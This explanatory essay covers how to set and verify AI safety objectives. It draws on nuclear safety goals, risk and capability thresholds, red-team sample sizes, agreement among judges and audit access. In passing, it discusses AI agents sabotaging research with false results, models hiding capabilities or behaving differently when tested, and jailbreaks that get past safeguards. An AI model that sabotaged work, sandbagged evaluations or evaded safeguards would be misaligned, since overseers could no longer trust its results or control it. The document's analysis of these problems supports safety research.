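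"The classifier blocks these requests" is a much better objective, because requests arrive on the developer's servers and the developer controls whether an answer goes out. But the objective has to define "these requests" by their text. An objective that covers "requests from people who intend harm" depends on intentions, which the developer can't observe. The classifier also can't stop anyone who runs a stolen copy of the model, so the company's security team needs a separate objective.

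The general remedy is to divide a goal until each piece can be assigned to one party or component. For the aircraft at Warsaw, one piece would go to the wheel sensor and another to the autopilot. For biological weapons, a developer could be responsible for the goals for its classifier and its security, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders, and health agencies could watch for outbreaks. The developer can't make a DNA company screen its orders, so it has to treat the other parties' work as an assumption. Only a government is well placed to check that the pieces together achieve the original goal.

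The test is stricter than everyday ideas of responsibility. Developers influence the chance of a catastrophe even though they don't control it, and a company could misuse the test to deny responsibility for any harm that happens outside its servers. The test is a good guide to what engineers should work towards, but it doesn't determine who should be held responsible for the damage.

### The American nuclear cascade

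The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used numbers to connect most of the levels. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that the agency set quantitative safety goals. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the Commission began trying out a draft in 1983 and adopted a final policy in August 1986. The table shows the current levels.

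| Level | Objective | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Goals in words | People near a plant bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society is comparable to or less than that from competing ways of generating electricity, without adding significantly to other risks | None |
| Prompt deaths | For an average person within 1 mile, at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | 5 in 10 million a year |
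| Cancer deaths | For people within 10 miles, at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes | 2 in 1 million a year |
| Large early release | Radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| Core damage | The reactor's fuel suffers severe damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |

The 1986 policy states the goals in words and gives the two percentages. The yearly figures for deaths come from 2019 industry guidance, which the NRC endorsed with clarifications in 2020. These figures imply that an average American's yearly risk of death is about 1 in 2,000 from accidents and 1 in 500 from cancer.

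The cascade's domain assumptions are the ratios that connect its lower figures to the health objectives. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years and one such accident in ten leads to a large early release, a large early release happens once in 100,000 years. If a person living nearby then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of dying promptly, the yearly risk to that person is at most 5 in 10 million, which is the limit for prompt deaths. The core-damage figure meets the cancer objective if an accident gives each person within ten miles at most a 1 in 50 chance of a fatal cancer.

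The NRC needed the lower levels because nobody can check the health objectives directly. Among a million people living near nuclear plants, about 2,000 would die of cancer each year from other causes, and the objective allows two more, which is too few to detect in the statistics. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), a paper from an advocacy group for new reactor designs, calls direct measurement of such deaths close to infeasible. Core damage is easier to check. At the permitted rate, a hundred reactors would be expected to have one such accident in a hundred years, and engineers can estimate the rate from failures of pumps, valves and power supplies, which are common enough to count.

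Dividing the risk also makes it easier to argue for a very small number. In 1980 the advisory committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years, because of possible earthquakes, sabotage and multiple simultaneous failures. It therefore proposed separate limits for preventing a melt and for containing one. An operator can then argue that the yearly chance of a melt is 1 in 10,000 and that containment would fail in 1 in 10 melts, without having to prove the combined figure of 1 in 100,000 directly. Multiplying the two is valid only if the containment's chance of failing has been estimated for the accidents that damage the core, since an earthquake could break both.

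#### How the numbers were fitted together

The core-damage figure is older than the goals it now supports, although the cascade looks as though the Commission started with the goals and calculated downwards. The figure appeared in the advisory committee's 1980 proposal and in the 1983 trial policy. The Commission left it out in 1986 and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark".

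The figure for releases was harder to set. In 1986 the Commission proposed that a large release should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but did not define "large". Its staff spent years trying to define it. In 1990 the Commission believed that the limit was within a factor of ten of the health objectives, but in 1993 the staff found that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than those objectives. The Commission let them stop work on a definition. In 1997 the staff proposed the present figure for large *early* releases, which they had derived from the objective for prompt deaths.

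That episode went against one of the advisory committee's guidelines, that lower-level goals should not be so strict that they create a new policy by accident. The committee also wanted each level of goals to be consistent with the level above, to simplify that level, and to be understandable to the public. These guidelines would also suit AI. If a company sets a maximum test score so low that every useful model would exceed it, the company has in effect banned useful models, regardless of how much risk its policy allows.

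The NRC decided in 1990 that the uncertainties were too large for the nuclear figures to serve as licensing requirements. Operators had to follow detailed regulations, and the advisory committee wanted the NRC to use the goals to judge whether those regulations were good enough. Since the late 1990s the figures have also influenced decisions about individual plants. Under the guidance, an operator whose plant exceeds one of the figures is expected to propose only changes that lower the risk or leave it the same. Writers on AI sometimes describe the figures as stricter than this. For example, *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating high-risk AI, says that reactor designs "must show" that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

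Nuclear Innovation Alliance points out that American plants meet the derived limits even though their builders never calculated them. It attributes this to overlapping rules on siting, design and operation that had already limited the risk. This is evidence against replacing ordinary engineering rules with a numerical goal, although we would also expect the plants to meet the limits if the numbers were chosen with existing plants in mind.

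#### What the cascade leaves out

The NRC's policy measures harm in deaths, so no limit derived from it covers contaminated land. NRC staff raised this omission in 1997, citing Chernobyl, and the agency discussed it again after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In 2013 the Commission chose to update its cost-benefit guidance and leave the goals unchanged. An AI objective measured only in deaths would likewise fail to cover a rigged election, however carefully engineers derived lower-level objectives from it.

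There is also no objective for how well people run a plant. The advisory committee wanted one, because the existing methods mostly analysed plant design, but it had none to propose. The Commission agreed that operation was vital and told its staff to treat it as a major source of uncertainty. AI developers have the same difficulty when staff misconfigure a well-designed sandbox.

The derived limits are also specific to one technology. Nuclear Innovation Alliance traces them to assumptions about a large water-cooled reactor with a thermal power of 2,441 megawatts. A 5-megawatt microreactor has about one five-hundredth of that power and far less radioactive material to release, so the same limit on core damage protects its neighbours much more than the health objectives require. This reasoning is sound, although the group has an interest in looser limits for new designs.

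The NRC has since let developers of new reactors derive more of the lower-level objectives themselves. Under a rule it affirmed on 25 March 2026, applicants who choose a new licensing route propose their own risk metrics and performance objectives, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a commentary by the law firm K&L Gates. The regulator then has to judge whether each applicant's lower-level objectives follow from the higher ones. Overseers of AI companies face much the same task, except that most AI companies also choose their own top-level objectives.

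### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The nuclear cascade is relevant to AI developers' choice between limiting risk and limiting capability. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, describes risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds, because they address the harm itself, but harder to evaluate reliably.

Koessler and her co-authors recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The NRC reached a similar arrangement, with a limit on harm at the top and, below it, quantities that are easier to measure. Koessler and her co-authors also argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to define acceptable risk, and that risk thresholds should inform decisions more directly if risk estimates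 improve.

*Affirmative safety* gives risk thresholds a larger role. Regulators would set a limit for each category of risk, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for a widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The list gives no period for these limits, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is a hundred times greater than 1 in 100,000 per century. Before developers could comply, a regulator would have to specify the period and whether each limit applies per model or per company.

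Companies' current frameworks mostly set objectives in terms of capability. OpenAI defines severe harm partly by risk, as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It then sorts models into "risk tiers" by what they can do. A model reaches the top cybersecurity tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. This follows the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which asks developers to define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and allows them to add estimates of risk.

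A tester can check the cyber tier by giving the model well-defended systems to attack. The result is little help in predicting how many criminals will use the model or how quickly defenders will repair the flaws it finds. The same capability could pose a small risk one year and a large one the next. OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, but its criteria for that decision include no figure for the probability. An overseer could therefore confirm that a model had reached a tier without being able to tell whether OpenAI had accepted too much risk.

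Capability thresholds are a poor fit for two of OpenAI's other categories, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations during elections, OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. Writing a persuasive message is an ordinary ability, and the harm depends on who sends it and to how many people. For loss of control, a model reaches OpenAI's middle tier partly by being able to evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Such a model might hide the ability being tested, so a low score would be poor evidence that it was below the threshold. The overseer would need other evidence, for instance from the model's internal workings.

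A capability threshold is still the better basis for a decision when the ability is one that a model can't easily hide and that matters in almost any circumstances, because the developer can observe the ability before release but can't observe the harm. But someone should write down the risk threshold that the capability threshold is supposed to serve. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether changing the capability threshold would make people less safe.

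### Working down from a tolerated risk

A simplified calculation shows how a setter could get from a limit on risk to a target for a safeguard. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that:

- a developer faces 10 serious attempts a year to misuse its model for a biological attack;
- an attempt that gets past the safeguards has a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe;
- the government tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year from this developer.

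If *b* is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, the expected number of catastrophes a year is 10 × *b* × 0.02, or 0.2*b*. For numbers this small, it is almost the same as the probability of at least one catastrophe. The developer stays within the limit if

0.2*b* ≤ 0.0001

so *b* can be at most 0.0005, which is 1 in 2,000. The safeguards team now has a target that it can work towards and a red team can try to test, although showing such a low rate takes thousands of realistic attempts.

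The target depends on two guesses, the number of attempts a year and the 2% figure. If there are 100 attempts a year instead of 10, the permitted rate drops to 1 in 20,000, and if there is only one, it rises to 1 in 200. A tenfold error in the 2% figure has the same effect. If both guesses are ten times too low, the permitted rate drops to 1 in 200,000. A safeguard that exactly met the original target would then leave a risk of 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times what the government tolerates.

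Both guesses are hard to improve. A developer can count the attempts it notices, but it most needs to know about the ones it misses. There is hardly any direct evidence about the chance that a successful bypass ends in catastrophe. That chance also rises with the model's capability, which is how the capability threshold enters the calculation. A more capable successor therefore needs better safeguards even if the number of attackers stays the same.

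The word "attempt" also needs a careful definition. This calculation counts a thousand differently worded prompts from one attacker as one attempt. If each prompt had the same independent chance of getting through, that chance would have to be about 1 in 2 million for the whole attempt to succeed 1 time in 2,000. A developer that tested single prompts and found a bypass rate of 1 in 2,000 might appear to have met the target, but on the same assumption this attacker would get through about 40% of the time. The actual rate could be lower, because the developer might ban the attacker early, or higher, because attackers learn from each failure. It can also change suddenly if someone publishes a jailbreak that works for everyone.

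So the calculation can rule out some safeguards, but it can't certify any. Even if both guesses are ten times too high, the permitted rate is only 1 in 20. A safeguard that lets through 1 attempt in 10 fails under every combination of guesses considered here, so the government can reject it without settling the argument about attackers. Whoever sets the target should publish the guesses with it, so that others can redo the calculation when better evidence is available.

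### From a safety claim to research tasks

A setter can use the same procedure before any safeguard exists, to decide what researchers should work on. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, tried this in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, 2025). The paper starts with a claim that a developer would one day like to make: an AI agent doing research inside the company won't sabotage the work, for example by producing false results, even though it is able to.

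The sketch relies on a training method called debate. One AI system gives an answer, another points out flaws in it, and a judge, who may know less than either, decides which has argued better. Training rewards the winner. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend, so honesty becomes the winning strategy. Buhl and her co-authors then break the top claim into four smaller ones, each of which raises questions that researchers could start on now.

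The agent must have become good at debate. It might not if it deliberately avoids trying certain strategies during training, so that training never rewards them. Researchers therefore need ways to guarantee that the agent explores properly.

Good performance in debate must also imply that the agent is mostly honest. One known obstacle is an argument so long and complicated that neither the opponent nor the judge can find its flaw. Theorists can look for rules of debate under which the honest side still wins, and experimenters can study how often human judges make mistakes.

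The agent must not become significantly less honest after the company deploys it. In the sketch, the developer continues training the agent during deployment, but it remains an open question how much training is enough to catch a change in time.

Finally, the work must tolerate some errors. The developer has to find out which research tasks could go badly wrong after a single false result.

One team can observe and control these tasks much more easily than it can "the agent won't commit sabotage". A theorist, for example, can prove something about the rules of a debate without access to a company's models. But "mostly honest" and "some errors" still need numbers, and each number depends on the other. If an agent reports a million results a year and the company can tolerate 100 false ones, the agent has to be honest 99.99% of the time. If a single false result could ruin a safety test, even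 99.99% is too low. Until someone supplies such figures for a real company, the four claims could each appear satisfied without together supporting the top-level claim.

If debate doesn't work, researchers can drop most of the questions about its rules. Some of the remaining work would carry over to another method, since the developer would still need to know how many errors the company can tolerate.

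### When nobody can specify the task

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the engineering tradition of specifying objectives in advance can be applied unchanged to general AI. Engineers who build something that has to work the first time know exactly what it should do in every situation that matters. For example, a sensor must report a measurement at a fixed interval within a certain error, and a bridge must carry a given load in a given wind. Nobody could write such a description for an AI that could found and run a company on its own, because much of its value would come from doing things that nobody had thought of.

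A safety objective doesn't have to describe the task. The NRC's goals limit deaths near a reactor without specifying how to generate electricity. Similarly, a limit such as "no large-scale theft, and no interference with attempts to shut the system down" could apply to an AI running a company, whatever business it chose.

Byrnes considers a version of this reply in which the specification only forbids things like breaking the law. He answers that nobody knows how to engineer even that with the understanding and testing that reliable systems need. His main worry is that the AI will act in circumstances very different from any in which people could safely test it. Similarly, a car that never fails on a dry indoor track may skid on its first wet road, however many laps it has done.

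The reply shows that people can write a useful objective for general AI at the most general level, but the objection still applies at more specific levels, where someone has to turn "no large-scale theft" into behaviour that a tester can check in situations nobody has imagined. A list of 500 forbidden actions would be easy to verify but would omit any new ones the AI invents. For a narrower system, such as a model that answers questions about biology behind a classifier, developers can describe the dangerous situations well enough to set a target for the safeguards. For an AI with as much freedom as a company founder, they can state the limit now but don't yet have a reliable way to derive tests from it.

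## What makes an objective verifiable

An overseer can enforce an objective only if people who had no part in the work can find out whether the developer met it. Economists who study contracts distinguish this condition from a weaker one, in which both parties to a deal know what happened but can't prove it to anyone else.

### What the parties know and what a court can establish

In 1988 Oliver Hart and John Moore analysed a deal between a buyer and a seller who learn, after signing, what the goods are worth to the buyer and what they cost the seller to make. Both parties can observe these facts, but neither can prove them to a court, so they aren't verifiable. A contract that ties the price to them won't help either side in a dispute. The court can establish only simpler things, such as whether the seller delivered and how much the buyer paid.

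AI companies can easily make promises that insiders can judge but an overseer cannot verify. If a developer promises a "serious" attempt to break its own safeguards, the head of its red team and its chief executive may both know that this year's attempt was half-hearted. An overseer who arrives later finds a report, a list of attacks and two people who disagree about what "serious" means. OpenAI's condition for resuming its largest training run in 2026, "more evidence of alignment", has the same weakness.

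Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the economics of incomplete contracts to AI. They compare the reward a designer writes for a model to a contract that doesn't specify the intended behaviour in every situation. Contracts between people are usually incomplete too, perhaps necessarily, but external structures such as law and custom support them. A developer's safety objective is closer to an ordinary contract than a model's reward is, because a regulator or a court can question a company's staff and demand its records. Whoever sets the objective therefore doesn't have to foresee everything, but must include something a third party can verify.

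Suppose a regulator accuses a developer of missing the objective about novices and biological weapons, and the two sides go before a tribunal. The members of the tribunal may disagree about what "significant help" means. They may have no way to examine the model. The testers may have run too few tests to reveal a problem, or the developer may have picked the tests it expected to pass. Avoiding these failures gives four conditions for a verifiable objective:

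- **Clear wording:** independent people who look at the same facts reach the same verdict.
- **Obtainable evidence:** the overseer can get the facts that the verdict depends on.
- **Sufficient test power:** if the developer had missed the objective, the tests would probably have shown it.
- **A result the developer can't quietly shape:** the developer can't improve the verdict without either meeting the objective or leaving traces that the overseer would notice.

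### How often judges agree

Objectives for model behaviour should be among the easiest to check. Researchers have tested the wording of such objectives by giving several judges the same answers from a model and asking whether each answer complies with a published specification.

Raw agreement can mislead here, because two judges who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree. Statisticians therefore use Cohen's kappa:

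κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. They generated requests that set two legitimate values against each other and collected answers from OpenAI's models. Three models from different companies (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then judged 5,000 answers using the full specification. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42 across all three judges. Claude flagged 48% of the answers as problematic, and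 the other two about 36% each.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the text, not to mistakes. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model outlined one from other mainstream topics. o3 found no falsehood in it, but Claude judged that omitting two well-established theories breached the requirement of factual accuracy. OpenAI could settle this by adding one sentence about omissions. Judges would probably agree more often on ordinary requests than on these deliberately difficult ones, but people trying to misuse a model also look for difficult cases.

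In some difficult cases, no answer complies with the written objective. When five OpenAI models differed sharply in how they handled a request, all five broke the specification in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% when they behaved alike. Zhang and colleagues traced some of these failures to conflicting principles, such as assuming that users mean well and withholding risky information. Judging answers more carefully does not help a developer whose objective forbids every available answer.

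Human judges don't necessarily do better. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked three paid annotators whether 60 answers complied with OpenAI's specification, and the kappas for the three pairs were 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low values to the rarity of violations, an effect also described in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their boundaries. If two judges each flag 2 answers out of 100, with no overlap, they agree on 96, but chance alone would produce agreement on slightly more than 96, so kappa is −0.02. That low kappa matters to an overseer looking for violations, because the two judges don't agree on a single one.

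People agree more when they judge narrow questions. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users contradict them, two experts labelled the same 100 answers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.91 on whether the model had explicitly apologised, but only 0.54 on what had happened to the disputed claim. A model judge did about as well as the second expert on the disputed claim, so the difficulty probably came from the question. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), another evaluation of model behaviour, people judged whether an answer contained one particular violation. Pairs of them agreed 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

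Whoever sets an objective can also measure how often judges disagree about how it applies, and rewrite it until they disagree less. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five models apply 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles to real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models generally agreed more often when the researchers told them how to read a rule, for instance by its literal text or by its purpose, although the best instruction varied from rule to rule.

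He and colleagues then reworded five other troublesome rules and tested them on a single model that read each rule in twelve different ways. One rule had required an answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version only forbade promoting or condoning them, and disagreement, on a scale where zero means unanimity, fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who reviewed the change saw no substantial shift in meaning, but the new rule requires less. A soup recipe complies with it, while a strict reader could say that the same recipe breaks the old rule because it does nothing to oppose torture. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may still differ from what the rule's author intended.

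Judges can agree on a verdict that defeats the purpose of a rule. Under OpenAI's specification, models were supposed to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. When a user asked how to resuscitate an unconscious friend beside a pool, three models gave instructions, and every judge in Ahmed and colleagues' study marked all three answers as violations. The wording was clear enough for the judges to agree, but a model that obeyed it might have let someone die. A setter should therefore test a draft on cases where the right answer is obvious, as well as on cases where judges might disagree.

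### A threshold with two readings

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that accelerate AI research. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, referred to compressing two years of past AI progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the first and said the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance.

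The same model can cross the threshold on one reading and fall well short on the other. Suppose half of AI progress comes from larger computers and half from researchers' work. A model that doubles researchers' productivity then makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. On these assumptions, Anthropic chose the reading under which a model would cross the threshold later. An overseer applying version 3.0 would have had to choose between the readings, probably with a particular model and its release date in mind.

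In February 2026, Anthropic reported a problem with an earlier threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. The company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Clearer wording would not have solved this problem. A weak model fails so many research tasks that it is clearly below the threshold. As models approach the threshold, the verdict depends more on judgement, which makes the threshold hardest to verify when it starts to matter.

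Anthropic responded by making its duty depend less on the judgment of whether a model had crossed the threshold. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. An outsider can easily check that such a report exists, but someone still has to judge its quality.

### How many trials a low failure rate needs

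The previous calculation of tolerated risk ended with a target for safeguards, that at most 1 serious attempt in 2,000 gets past them. Suppose a red team makes *n* attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the probability of this clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The overseer wants to know how large *p* could be without making the clean result surprising. By the usual convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The limit is therefore the value of *p* for which

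(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So

p ≈ 3/n

After *n* trials without a failure, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. To lower that limit to 1 in 2,000, the red team needs about 6,000 such trials.

An attempt still covers everything that one attacker tries. If each attempt takes a skilled tester a working day, 6,000 attempts would occupy one person for about 27 years. Outside evaluators get far less time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release but received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation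 often needs 20 business days or more. At one attempt per tester per day, a four-day test of safeguards would need 1,500 testers to make 6,000 attempts. Automated attackers could work much faster, but the developer would have to show that they attack as well as skilled people do.

A test that permits no breaches can also fail good safeguards. A safeguard that lets through exactly 1 attempt in 2,000 meets the target but has only a 5% chance of getting through 6,000 attempts without a breach. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to let through no more than about 1 in 57,000. Allowing one breach is fairer, but the red team then needs about 9,500 attempts to support the same claim. The acceptance criterion should state the number of permitted breaches before testing starts, because afterwards a developer can always find a reason to excuse one more.

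Unclear wording weakens the test further. If the judges overlook one successful attempt in five, 6,000 trials with no recorded successes support an upper limit of only 1 in 1,600 on the success rate. If they wrongly count 1 harmless exchange in 1,000 as a breach, even a perfect safeguard would appear to fail about six times in 6,000 trials. Judges who agree as poorly as those in the studies above couldn't settle a claim about such a low rate.

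Some objectives require a result that no available test can show. Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin for its evaluations, based on a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin, and that it couldn't confidently predict the margin with its techniques. The company relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

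#### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* limit applies only if the trials are representative, meaning that the red team's attempts resemble those of future attackers and don't depend on one another. Attackers break this condition because they learn. Suppose there are 10,000 strategies and only one works. A red team that picks a strategy at random each time succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, which is well within the target. It has about a 55% chance of finishing 6,000 attempts without finding the flaw. If an attacker later finds the strategy and posts it online, anyone can copy it and get past the safeguard every time.

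Repetition within the red team causes a similar problem. If its 6,000 attempts are 60 ideas, each tried 100 times with small changes, the team may have only 60 independent trials, which would make the limit 1 in 20.

Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the test's specific settings. An honest claim about a safeguard therefore has to describe the attackers as well as the failure rate. "At most 1 in 2,000 against trained biologists with a week each and no published jailbreak" is testable. The overseer can also see from it when to repeat the test, for example after someone publishes a jailbreak.

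#### Very reliable systems

Aviation regulators wanted some flight-control systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this by testing a single computer would take three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, concluded that testing could not establish such low failure rates for software.

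They also examined a shortcut in which several teams write separate versions of a program, so that if one version fails, another may still work. Engineers can multiply the versions' failure rates only if the versions fail independently, and proving independence takes about as much testing as proving the original claim. AI developers who stack safeguards face the same problem. If a classifier misses 1 attempt in 50 and later monitoring misses 1 in 40, the combined miss rate is 1 in 2,000 only if the attempts that get past the classifier are no more likely than others to get past the monitoring.

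In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They argued that someone who has watched a system run without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should expect a roughly even chance that it will run for as long again without failing. After 6,000 failed attacks, the chance that the next 6,000 will all fail is therefore about even, provided that the attackers stay the same. Evidence about a system's design can improve on this, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could be enough to establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

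Buhl and colleagues give, as an example, a threshold of one catastrophe in ten million years. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming that a system meets it would take 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. For harms that rare, an overseer of AI has to rely largely on evidence of how the developer designed and tested the system, as aviation regulators do for software. The overseer should describe the verdict as a judgement about the developer's work, not as a measurement of risk.

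### What outsiders can get to see

Whether evidence is obtainable depends on how far the developer lets the overseer in.

| Access | What an outsider can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released model | Whether it answers particular requests, and whether a known jailbreak works | What it could do without safeguards, and whether other users get the same version |
| Internal access to models, logs and staff | What the unprotected model can do, whether the company tested the version it released, and how it handled the misuse it detected | Misuse that the company never detected, and anything that staff conceal |
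| Documents | Whether tests took place on time, who approved a release, and what managers knew | Whether the tests were any good, and anything that nobody wrote down |

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and others propose grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence each audit can justify. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. From the grade, a reader can tell whether auditors who reported no breach searched the company's systems or only read what the company gave them.

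Developers often object that deeper access would expose trade secrets or dangerous information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how two countries that distrust each other could still test each other's models, and much of it applies to a company and its regulator. Both parties must be sure that the test is run on the right model, doesn't leak either side's secrets, and is effective.

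A trusted execution environment could help with the first two. It is a protected area of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved and doesn't reveal either side's data to the other. The developer supplies the model's weights, the evaluator supplies the questions, and both learn only the agreed result. The environment can also help confirm that the weights match those in the released product. A regulator could therefore test a model with dangerous biology questions without showing them to the developer, who then couldn't train the model on them.

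Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a well-resourced government, but add that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and install cameras. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews can also help to verify many kinds of claim. However, neither sealed processors nor inspections can make a poor test informative. Scher and Thiergart expect that many important properties of AI systems may remain hard to verify even after engineers solve the security problems, because the science of evaluation is still young.

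### Results the developer can shape

Access doesn't help much if the developer controls what the evidence shows. The simplest way to control it is to repeat a test and report only the best run. A safeguard that lets through 1 attempt in 2,000 has a 5% chance of blocking every attempt in an automated test of 6,000. If the developer can run the test 20 times in private, the chance of at least one such result rises to 64%. An overseer who sees only that result would think the safeguard better than it is. To prevent this, the developer can register each test with the overseer before running it, so that the overseer can tell when a result is missing.

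A developer can also get a low capability score by testing the model without much effort. In its 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but an outsider who had seen only the scores could not have told whether a low score was due to a weak model or a weak test. The acceptance criterion for a capability objective should therefore specify the testing effort as well as the score. More effort may still not be enough if a model recognises the test and behaves differently.

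A model judge's verdict can depend on whether it considers a rule alone or alongside others. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six model judges 500 conversations and 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's specification. Each judge considered every rule separately and all the rules together. In one conversation, a model told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when given the full set of rules.

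Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules produced significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and nearly all the shifts were towards leniency. With only two rules, the judge's overall verdict conflicted with its separate verdicts in 10% to 30% of conversations, rising to 40% to 80% with all 57 rules.

Some of that increase may simply reflect the number of rules, because Liao and colleagues count a conversation as a violation if the judge finds any one rule broken. If a judge wrongly found a violation in just 1% of its separate verdicts, and these errors were independent, 57 rules would produce at least one false alarm in about 44% of conversations. The experiment can't show whether the judges were too lenient with the full set or too harsh with single rules. Such frequent disagreement is a problem for an overseer either way, because a developer that tried both methods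 could report the more favorable result and truthfully describe it as the verdict of an independent judge. Naming the judge, the instructions and the format in the acceptance criterion would prevent this, and it takes almost no effort if the setter does it before the results are in.

### Whether only trivial objectives pass

These four conditions could be read as favoring trivial objectives. OpenAI's old rule that refusals should typically take one sentence does well on all of them. Ahmed and colleagues found it straightforward to evaluate, anyone can query the model, a few hundred requests are enough for a useful estimate, and a developer can hardly fake short refusals. But the length of a refusal hardly affects whether anyone dies. Similarly, the experts in the study of user disagreement agreed most about apologies, which matter much less than whether the model abandoned a correct claim.

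Scher and Thiergart suggest that ideal international coordination might allow AI development only with an approved safety case. But they focus on limiting the computing power used in training, partly because researchers don't yet understand safety cases well enough to discuss how to verify them. Inspectors can count chips, but the number of chips is only a rough guide to danger.

No important objective meets all four conditions perfectly, but a setter can state how far it meets each one. Suppose 20 outside biologists spend 30 working days each attacking a model's safeguards, making one attempt a day under a plan they registered in advance. None of the 600 attempts succeeds, and two judges working separately agree on 98% of the verdicts. If the attempts were independent and the judges missed no successful ones, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the safeguards let through at most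 about 1 attempt in 200 from people of that skill. That limit is ten times the target rate of 1 in 2,000, and anyone deciding on a release can see the size of the gap. The result is still useful because it would rule out a safeguard that lets through 1 attempt in 10.

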